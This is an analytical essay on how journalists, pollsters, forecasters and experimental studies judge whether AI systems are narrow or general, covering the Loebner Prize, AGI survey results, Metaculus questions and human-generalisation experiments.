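According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes GPT-3's early days and ChatGPT's first year. They found fascination with ChatGPT, but also a recurring assumption that AI's effects were unavoidable and its course uncertain, so the coverage was not simply hype. Reporters can treat AI as inevitable without exaggerating what any system can do, but Magalhães thinks doing so still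 served the interests of big technology companies, because it leaves little room for people who want to resist AI.

### One "AI" that can do everything

*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, an analysis of British news, is the study closest to the question of breadth. It argues that outlets' choice of sources and comparisons creates the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together can solve nearly any problem. Even if no individual article calls a narrow system general, someone who reads on Monday that AI can spot tumours, on Tuesday that AI can drive and on Wednesday that AI can write poems may conclude that a single AI does all three.

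This is an interpretation of the articles rather than a count, but some that Fast and Horvitz quote fit it well. In 1997 the Times reported that pundits were calling Deep Blue's rematch with the chess champion Garry Kasparov "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". In 2010, the year before Siri came to the iPhone, an article headlined "Computers Learn to Listen, and Some Talk Back" reported that experts expected smart machines to tutor students, assist surgeons and drive cars. These predictions may have been reasonable, but recognising speech does not by itself bring a computer closer to performing surgery.

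Tech Policy Press found that New York Times coverage often lacked clear definitions of particular AI technologies, and counted 180 uses of "chatbot" or "chatbots" in its sample of articles. The word covers both ELIZA and ChatGPT, despite the difference in what they can do. Nieman Lab's *"AI" discourse as misinformation* criticizes journalists for writing "AI" without distinguishing between generative AI, the products people use, and AGI.

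The term "AGI" has since become common in the news. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes it as a former "fringe idea" that had become "a rallying cry for leading AI labs". In *The media reckons with AGI*, Hashim urged newsrooms to take the possibility of AGI seriously, comparing their caution to their mishandling of early warnings about climate change. But the term's meaning still varies between stories. The summary of Wong's Atlantic article *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (2026) refers to predictions of "an all-powerful AI", which is a much stronger claim than that a system can do many things about as well as a person.

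### Headlines from the Loebner Prize to Astra

Individual stories show what evidence a reporter had and whom the reporter asked, which a word count can't. But they can't show what was typical, because the headlines that survive in other people's articles are the striking ones.

Shortly before the first Loebner contest in November 1991, the philosopher W. V. Quine, who sat on the prize committee, told The Harvard Crimson (1991) that he didn't think anybody would be fooled. The day after the contest, the San Jose Mercury News ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". This was literally true of Joseph Weintraub's whimsical program, but it left out that the program's topic excused nonsense and that the other five programs had fooled hardly anyone. The Wall Street Journal's more careful headline described a "game of imitating human beings", and its reporter noted that Weizenbaum was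 disturbed by how easily people were fooled.

The contest's organiser, the psychologist Robert Epstein, expressed both the hype and the dismissal. According to Shieber, Epstein said in a speech after the event that there had been little progress in 25 years, then wrote in an article that thinking computers would be "a new race, a sentient companion to our own". A journalist could have quoted him accurately for either view. The two views did not come years apart, as they should have if the press had swung from one to the other.

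Four months later, Discover (1992) told its readers not to believe news accounts that made computers sound close to human intelligence. Its reporter interviewed Weintraub's program, as Tiku did with LaMDA thirty years later. When the reporter congratulated the program on its win and asked how it felt, it repeated the whole question and added, "I am not a sarcastic fool like some people." This one-minute exchange was better evidence of the program's range than the contest result.

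Discover also quoted an outside expert, Doug Lenat, who was trying to give a computer common sense by entering millions of everyday facts. Lenat made the good criticism that restricting the questions made it harder to tell whether something was intelligent. But the article also reported, without a second opinion, his prediction that his own program would reach a critical mass of knowledge by 1994 and start learning by reading books. He expected it to win the contest if it entered, but no program ever won the grand prize.

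Later coverage was often sober. Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993) reported that a real version of HAL, the thinking computer in the film *2001*, was decades away, if it ever came. Eight people from the media, including the paper's editor, took part in the contest it described. The International Herald Tribune (2001) explained the rules and said the main prize was unlikely to be won soon. Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* emphasised the machines' failure in a later contest, although the organiser, Kevin Warwick, preferred to stress that they were "fooling some of the people some of the time".

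The claim that Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test in 2014 rested on an announcement by the University of Reading, which ran the event. GPT-4.5's far stronger result came out in 2025 in a research paper by Jones and Bergen. Goostman's result seems to have received much more press attention. One reason may be that reporters respond more to a declared first than to the strength of the evidence. ChatGPT had also made fluent conversation with a machine ordinary by 2025. But none of the large studies of news coverage described here includes both years, so they can't confirm or explain the difference.

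In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and pointed to the score of the company's model Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test on which people and machines attempt the same unfamiliar tasks. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) attributed the claim to OpenAI. It quoted the foundation behind the test, which said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and two Australian academics, Toby Walsh and Rebecca Johnson, who both doubted OpenAI's claim.

 

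As in 1991, reporters could find both enthusiasm and dismissal among people on the same side. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", and Information Age noted that Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Checking the claim is much harder than it was for Discover's reporter, who exposed Weintraub's program with one polite question. Walsh told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Finding them could take many people a long time, so a journalist with a deadline would probably have to rely on a test score or ask an expert.

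## Surveys and forecasts

Surveys can show how common an opinion is because pollsters can put the same question to a thousand people and count every answer, whereas a reporter chooses which experts to quote. But pollsters seldom ask whether a chatbot is narrow or general. They more often ask whether a product counts as AI, whether AI is smarter than people, or when some milestone will arrive, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

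### Which products count as AI

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *General attitudes toward AI*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, nearly seven years after Siri's launch. They listed ten products, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked some respondents which, if any, used artificial intelligence. They asked others the same question about automation, machine learning or robotics.

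Of the people asked about AI, 63% ticked virtual assistants, such as Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa (the examples given in *Appendix C* of the survey). Only 55% ticked smart speakers, although these run the same assistants. Most people did not tick Google Search, Google Translate or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. The figures are probably too low, because some people seem to have skipped obvious answers. For example, only 68% of those asked about robotics ticked industrial robots.

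Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the AI effect may be partly responsible, since people may stop thinking of a product as AI once it becomes commonplace. That would explain the answers about Google Search better than those about Siri, which was also commonplace by 2018. The other products that most people ticked were social robots, driverless cars and drones, so they may instead have been looking for machines that talk or move by themselves. Either way, people could call Siri AI without thinking it could do much.

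How many people say they use AI also depends on whether they count voice assistants. In a February 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans said they had used AI. The figure was 81% in a separate YouGov survey that gave generative AI and voice assistants as examples. The polls may have differed in other ways, but many people probably didn't think of voice assistants such as Alexa until prompted.

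### A calculator or a Swiss Army knife

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans through Prolific in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words and gave a reason. The researchers removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790. They grouped the metaphors into 20 types, using software and sorting by hand. Tools and brains were the most common, at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants at 8%.

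They measured how humanlike the metaphors were with AnthroScore, which Cheng had earlier applied to headlines. "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike, for example. They scored each metaphor's warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to words that people associate with those qualities. Over the period, humanlike metaphors became 34% more common and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

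The scoring method may account for some of this. The software rated "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding" as warm, which few readers would. But humanlikeness and competence moved in opposite directions, which fits the distinction between a system's manner and how well it performs. In individual answers, too, the more humanlike metaphors scored very slightly lower on competence on average.

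None of the three scores measures breadth. The "tool" group includes both calculators and Swiss Army knives, which imply nearly opposite judgments of how many things AI can do. One participant called AI a genius friend "who you can ask pretty much anything", which is a claim about breadth, but the scores covered only friendliness, brilliance and resemblance to a person. The researchers have published the data, so someone could code the answers for breadth.

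### Whether the public thinks AGI already exists

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to nonhuman minds, came closer to asking for a verdict in its 2023 AIMS survey. According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the results, the institute asked two samples of American adults (1,169 people between April and June and 1,099 in June and July) a question that began "If you had to guess, how many years from now". The institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the median guesses as two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

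Survey respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI. This order is contradictory if AGI means an AI with roughly human ability, as it does in many definitions. The Sentience Institute interprets "general" as referring only to breadth, so that AI would first become general and reach human level soon afterwards. But the survey did not define the terms, so many respondents may have been guessing what an unfamiliar phrase meant.

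The entertainment site BroBible reported that 30% of respondents believed AGI already existed, and explained AGI as AI that "can perform any task a human can". The respondents never saw that explanation, so the 30% doesn't measure how many believed that such an AI existed. Some may have said AGI existed because they thought ChatGPT was artificial, intelligent and useful for general purposes.

In a later poll by the company Public First (2025), just over 21% of Americans expected someone to build AGI before the end of the decade. If the AIMS medians had reflected a settled opinion, about half of the public would have expected it by 2025.

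The closest question that pollsters have repeated in recent years is about intelligence. YouGov asked American adults how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people", and offered "It already is" as one of the answers. In March 2024, 14% of 1,073 people chose that answer (YouGov, 2024), followed by 13% of 1,132 a year later (YouGov, 2025) and 10% of 1,099 between 31 March and 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The decline is small and may be partly chance, but the surveys show no rise during a period when language models improved greatly.

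"More intelligent than people" could mean better at everything, better at most things or better at things people find clever. The 2026 poll avoided much of this vagueness by also asking how capable AI was at 22 kinds of work, "compared to people who do these things professionally". Each respondent rated 15 of them, chosen at random. The table shows results for eight, leaving out respondents who were unsure.

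| Work | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% |
| Creating software | 34% | 20% | 24% |
| Predicting the weather | 33% | 23% | 22% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 17% | 39% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 16% | 54% |
| Conducting therapy | 10% | 14% | 55% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 8% | 13% | 55% |

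More than half of respondents thought AI was at least equal to professionals in four of the 22 fields: the first three in the table and personalised recommendations. Therapy, the job that ELIZA imitated, came near the bottom. The answers barely changed when YouGov asked how AI would compare in ten years. The share who expected it to be better than professional translators was 45%, slightly lower than the share who thought it already was, and the share for therapists rose only to 14%.

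These answers tell us more about AI's uneven abilities than a single question about intelligence could. But they aren't ratings of any one system, because different programs forecast the weather and drive cars. Even if everyone had rated AI above professionals in all 22 fields, they might have been thinking of a different narrow system for each field.

*Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* (2026) reports a July 2026 YouGov survey that asked 1,110 people about types of question instead of jobs. For questions requiring factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. Those who used AI a lot rated it higher on all three, but as with the Claude users in Anthropic's survey, it isn't clear whether using AI led to the higher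 ratings or the reverse.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers should know what the terms mean, and AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed those who publish at the field's leading conferences. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimated either the probability of reaching that point by certain years or the years by which the probability would reach certain levels. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reached 50% for this milestone and for full automation of labour.

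| Survey | Researchers who replied | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the obvious explanation, but the 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, so the groups surveyed were not identical. Individual researchers disagreed widely in every survey. In 2016, the averaged forecast was 30 years away for researchers from Asia and 74 years for those from North America.

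Forecasts for the second milestone depend heavily on wording. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the forecast dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to one group being more cautious. People who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind.

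From the same survey, a journalist could accurately use the first answer to report that experts expect machines to surpass people at everything by the middle of the century, or the second to report that experts expect people to keep an advantage in some jobs into the next century.

Neither question requires a general system. The definition refers to "machines" in the plural, so a very large collection of narrow machines, each the best at one task, would satisfy it. The respondents were predicting how much work machines would take over, which they could do without an opinion on whether GPT-4 was general. They also underestimated progress on language. In 2016 they expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them for students in 2022.

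The most quoted figure on researchers' views of AGI comes from a different survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 as part of a panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling up means making models larger and training them with more data and computing power.

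The question was about a route to AGI, so the figure does not show that three-quarters of experts judged present systems to be narrow, although people often cite it that way. A researcher who regarded language models as glorified autocomplete would have answered "unlikely", but so would one who thought them already remarkably broad and believed that AGI also had to learn from experience, which would take a new method. The second researcher might have expected someone to find that method within a year. Anyone who thought that AGI had already arrived would have had trouble answering.

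The figure has since come up in the 2026 debate in Nature. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four of the university's researchers argued there that AGI is already here. Their position is compatible with many of the AAAI answers if the respondents had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind.

### The "weakly general" question

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids some of these ambiguities by publishing the conditions that would settle each question. Anyone can make a prediction and revise it later, and the site scores people for accuracy and combines their predictions into a community forecast. Its best-known question about generality is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted by Anthony (2020), a user of the site. To count, a single system has to do four things:

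- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, which was for conversation in text
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to
- reach the level of the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams
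- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or describe its progress in the game, which rules out a bundle of four narrow programs.

Metaculus presumably included "weakly" in the question because it requires only four tasks. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* says that such a system should be able to do all the tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. Metaculus requires only these four, and says that a college-educated person could easily do each of them. The Decoder's version is a far harder test, so anyone who relied on it would think the forecast was much bolder than it is.

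The community's median date was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder. By 2022 it was October 2042, and shortly after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 it was January 2026. GPT-3 appeared during the first interval, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the second, when the date moved almost 17 years closer. But three readings are too few to show how much each system contributed. The second interval also included the release of Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. Gato came much closer than a chatbot to meeting the question's criteria.

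The forecast date then moved later. One later snapshot from Metaculus had a median of 19 April 2027, with a one-in-four chance of a date before 9 January 2026 and the same chance of one after 5 June 2030. At the end of October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027. The expected wait had still shortened, from nearly three years in 2023 to about two. The date may have moved because forecasters noticed that companies had little reason to enter their best models for an old Atari game.

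In March 2026 a claim circulated that the game was the only condition left. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) attributes it to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires one model to meet every condition, and these are three different models. GPT-3 also scored only about 78% in OpenAI's 2020 results on WinoGrande, a harder set of similar sentences that the question suggests using. Later models have scored much higher, so the game may still be the only condition left, even though the claim's examples are wrong.

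The Turing test condition is harder to settle. The Loebner contest ended in 2020, so no program can now win its award. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the condition as requiring a test in which reasonably well-informed judges try to expose the machine. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, so GPT-4.5's success with them may not count. The condition is also odd in a question about generality, because the win rates in that study were little evidence of breadth.

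A stricter Metaculus question drops the word "weakly". It requires a two-hour Turing test with images and sound as well as text, expert knowledge in many fields, and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. A language model without a robot body could therefore meet the weak question's criteria but not the strict question's, however many intellectual tasks it could do. In October 2025 the median forecast for the strict question was June 2033, more than five years later than the forecast for the weak one. In March 2026 Longterm Wiki recorded the strict forecast as September 2032.

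Forecasters on the same site also expected the first superintelligent AI about 33 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from October 2027, that would be mid-2030, almost three years before the date forecast for the first "general" AI in the strict question. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't have to be consistent, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the strict one. Still, a date quoted as "when forecasters expect AGI" is unclear without the question it answers.

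### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Every forecaster in the update now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

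The first of these forecasts is about one occupation, AI research. That work draws on programming, mathematics, experimental design and writing, so a machine that could replace the best researchers would have to be fairly broad, but it would not need to be able to teach a child or run a restaurant. The second forecast covers nearly all tasks, but it sets the standard at the level of top experts. A system that was only as good as an average adult at each of those tasks would miss that standard on every one, although it would be far more general than anything Weizenbaum or the designers of Siri had built.

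## Experiments on how people infer breadth from a few answers

Nobody can try a chatbot on every task, so anyone who calls one narrow or general is extrapolating from a few answers. Weizenbaum's visitors did this, and today's forecasters still do. In recent years economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this extrapolation. They show people how a system did on one question, ask what else it would get right, and compare the guesses with what it can do.

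### Why the inference works for people

A few answers are usually enough to judge what else a person can do. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly work out a restaurant tip, because people learn arithmetic first and those who are good at one kind of mathematics tend to be good at others.

Exams depend on a similar regularity. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define a "keystone" as the smallest set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they fully understand the concept. A keystone is a valid test of a machine only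 if the machine misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people do.

A made-up example shows how the inference can fail. Suppose half of all people are strong at maths and half are weak. Strong people solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak people solve 70% and 10%. An observer sees a stranger solve a hard problem. Out of 100 strangers, 30 strong people and 5 weak people would solve it, so the chance that this stranger is strong is 30 in 35, or 86%. The observer should now expect the stranger to solve about 91% of easy problems. If the stranger had failed an easy problem instead, the chance of being strong would be only 14%, and the observer should expect the stranger to solve about 17% of hard problems.

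If the stranger is replaced by a machine that solves 80% of problems, easy or hard, with its errors scattered at random, an observer who reasons as before will still expect 91% on easy problems after a hard success and 17% on hard problems after an easy failure. The true figure is 80% in both cases, so the observer is a little too optimistic in the first and far too pessimistic in the second. The observer calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that a single ability lies behind all the answers and that whatever people find hard is also hard for the machine. Real language models need not be this extreme, and how closely their abilities correlate is a statistical question.

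### What people conclude from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) used the term "human generalization function" for how people form expectations about other answers after seeing one. Participants recruited through Prolific first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments and never told participants which model they were judging.

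In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would, and used more of them as the survey went on. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, so people's inferences must follow a pattern. BERT predicted, for example, that seeing a language model answer a chemistry question wrongly makes people doubt that it can answer one about metabolism, but that seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom correctly doesn't change how well they expect it to do arithmetic. Wrong answers are also more likely than right ones to change people's minds (46% against 32%).

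People are thus more careful than the popular story of ELIZA suggests. After one good answer, they mostly extrapolate to subjects that seem related rather than assume the machine can do everything. But models can fail even on related questions. Meta's Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions the players held after some swaps in a football match, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but failed one about whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong. In both cases, participants who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

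Such mismatches can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions on each of these three subjects. She soon learns the first model's limits, gives it only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the second model solve a multivariable problem, she gives it all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 single-variable ones wrong.

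To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers used BERT to predict people's confidence and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. They scored each model from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when people were predicted to be confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. The two count equally for a user who relies on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, but doubt about a wrong answer counts 99 times as much for a user who insists on 99% certainty. The table shows four of the eight models.

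| Model | Score when errors are cheap (50% certainty) | Score when errors are costly (99% certainty) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when errors were penalized lightly and worst when they were penalized heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This is probably because a model that gets more of the first questions right raises people's expectations more often, which makes them less suspicious of its remaining errors.

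The reversal is small, though. When errors are weighted this heavily, the score is close to the average doubt people would feel about a model's wrong answers, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. That one-point gap could be due to chance, since each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score also averages over errors, so it doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer of them, and a cautious user might still be harmed less by using it. The more solid finding is that people would have had about 60% confidence in the wrong answers of either model, so GPT-4's much greater ability had not made its remaining errors any easier to anticipate.

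### Judging a machine by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that such mistakes come from human projection, people's assumption that tasks they find hard are also hard for AI. To test this, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success rate was almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems, much like that of the made-up machine above.

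The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right, which was close to its actual success rate. But they misjudged which problems it would solve, expecting it to solve about 90% of the easiest and only 65% of the hardest. For every ten-point increase in difficulty for humans, their confidence in ChatGPT fell by about three points, roughly half as much as the second group's confidence in a person.

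Participants also saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on one other problem. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. This is a good way to judge a student's ability, but ChatGPT's failure on an easy problem indicated the same level of ability as its failure on a hard one.

In another experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to a human or an AI and learned whether each choice had succeeded. Humans answered 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each type correctly. After 60 rounds, participants chose who would do ten final problems of each type. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would give an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone. Dreyfuss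 and Raux had predicted that people who assume AI finds the same problems hard as humans do would tend to assign everything to humans or everything to the AI, because they would take better performance on one type as a sign of greater ability in general.

They also varied how humanlike the AI seemed. For 59 participants, it had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw a neutral "black box". In the humanlike group, 34% gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the humanlike group (55% against 73%). The AI's success rates were the same in both groups, so the difference came from its presentation. The groups were small and participants lost little by choosing wrongly, but this is still better evidence than the interviews about Siri's jokes that a humanlike manner can distort people's judgment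 of what a system can do.

Human projection can also make people give up on a useful system. ParentData, a website for parents, has a chatbot called Dewey that occasionally misunderstands a question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expectant parents real examples of its mistakes. If someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake. Among parents who saw the more understandable kind of mistake, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind. Few in either group went on to use it (3.3% and 1.3%, about 15 and 6 people). Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who were put off had inferred too much from its odd mistakes.

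### Answers that only sound right

Participants in these experiments could see or find out whether an answer was right. In ordinary use, people often have to guess from the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answer, measured by the probability it gave that answer, with the confidence of people who had read only the question and the model's explanation. The study involved 301 people and three models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

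For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. So the models' confidence reflected information about their reliability that their explanations failed to convey. People also tended to be overconfident. This may partly be because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

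Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This resembles the ELIZA effect, except that here the fluent text was about the subject. When the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer, people's judgments became noticeably more accurate.

None of this measures breadth directly, because people rated one answer at a time. But someone who counts fluent wrong answers in several subjects as successes will overestimate how many subjects the model can handle.

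### Evidence from 2026

The models in these experiments are old, and people now have much more experience with chatbots. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a closely related experiment on how beliefs about an AI carry over from one kind of task to another. The researchers gave 240 Americans ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and the contents of pictures, in varying order. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and rated the AI's chances of getting the next one right. Instead of using a current model, the researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

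Participants who finished one task ten points more confident in the AI started the next three to four points more confident. Biswas and colleagues regard this as an error because they think a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task, but that seems too strict. The same system was apparently doing all three tasks, so if its abilities correlate at all, its record on one is some evidence about the next. Part of the effect may also come from some people being more optimistic about AI throughout. The participants' slow learning within each task is harder to excuse. They changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as their own stated expectations implied they should. A first impression of a chatbot may therefore persist despite considerable evidence against it.

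Expectations may shape people's opinions of a system even after they have used it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, another study from 2026, asked people about their confidence before and after tasks such as getting a chatbot to reproduce an image, and concluded that their ratings reflected expectations more than performance.

The questions that are hard for newer models also still differ from those that are hard for people, though less completely than they did for ChatGPT on the maths problems. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that no one had solved. In the English puzzles studied in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the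 words "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed them 98% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines many studies of AI systems that mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well the AI agreed with them.

Experts can make the same mistake as the public. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines using language models in place of people in psychology experiments, warns that when a model's answers resemble human ones, researchers may expect it to do well on related tasks, as a person would.

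### The AI effect in the laboratory

People can also underrate a machine through the AI effect, by deciding that whatever it has just done never needed intelligence. In 2023 the social psychologists Santoro and Monin published five studies of a related reaction, with 5,111 participants in total. They started with 20 human attributes. People thought AI shared some of these, such as using logic and language, and saw others, such as personality and beliefs, as distinctively human.

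According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people in the main test read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes, including morality and relationships.

So news about AI can change people's standards for being human, at least for a few minutes. But someone can decide that personality matters more to being human without thinking less of a machine's logic or changing their mind about how many things it can do. The experiment suggests a motive for the AI effect more than it shows people revising what counts as intelligence.

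*Defending humankind* comes closer because it holds the work constant. In four experiments with 1,708 people, participants judged the same artwork to be less creative when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Participants were therefore not judging the picture alone, though some may reasonably have thought that creativity depends on how an artist works.

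*AI-induced dehumanization* reports a different reaction from this defensive one. When machines show social and emotional abilities, people may see them as more humanlike and then see actual people, such as employees, as less human. People again contrasted humans with machines when the machines had abilities that people lack.

### When it is fair to change the test

AI researchers often accuse sceptics of raising the standard for intelligence whenever machines meet it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard quotes a friend who thinks that people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people dismiss each skill as mechanical once a machine has it, to keep humanity special. The article's example is chess, which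 was treated as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then suddenly mattered less.

But people had good reason to change their minds about chess. A human grandmaster can also hold a conversation, read a map and learn a new card game. Deep Blue could do none of these, so it showed that a machine could master chess without these abilities. Jefferson and Polanyi had already dismissed chess as a test in 1949, so the objection was not an excuse made up after the defeat.

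This suggests a way to judge whether critics are being fair when they drop a test that a machine has passed. They should be able to name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate, that people who pass almost always have, and that the machine lacks. Such an ability would show that the test was a poor proxy. Critics who can say only that the task turned out to be "just computation" have unfairly changed the standard.

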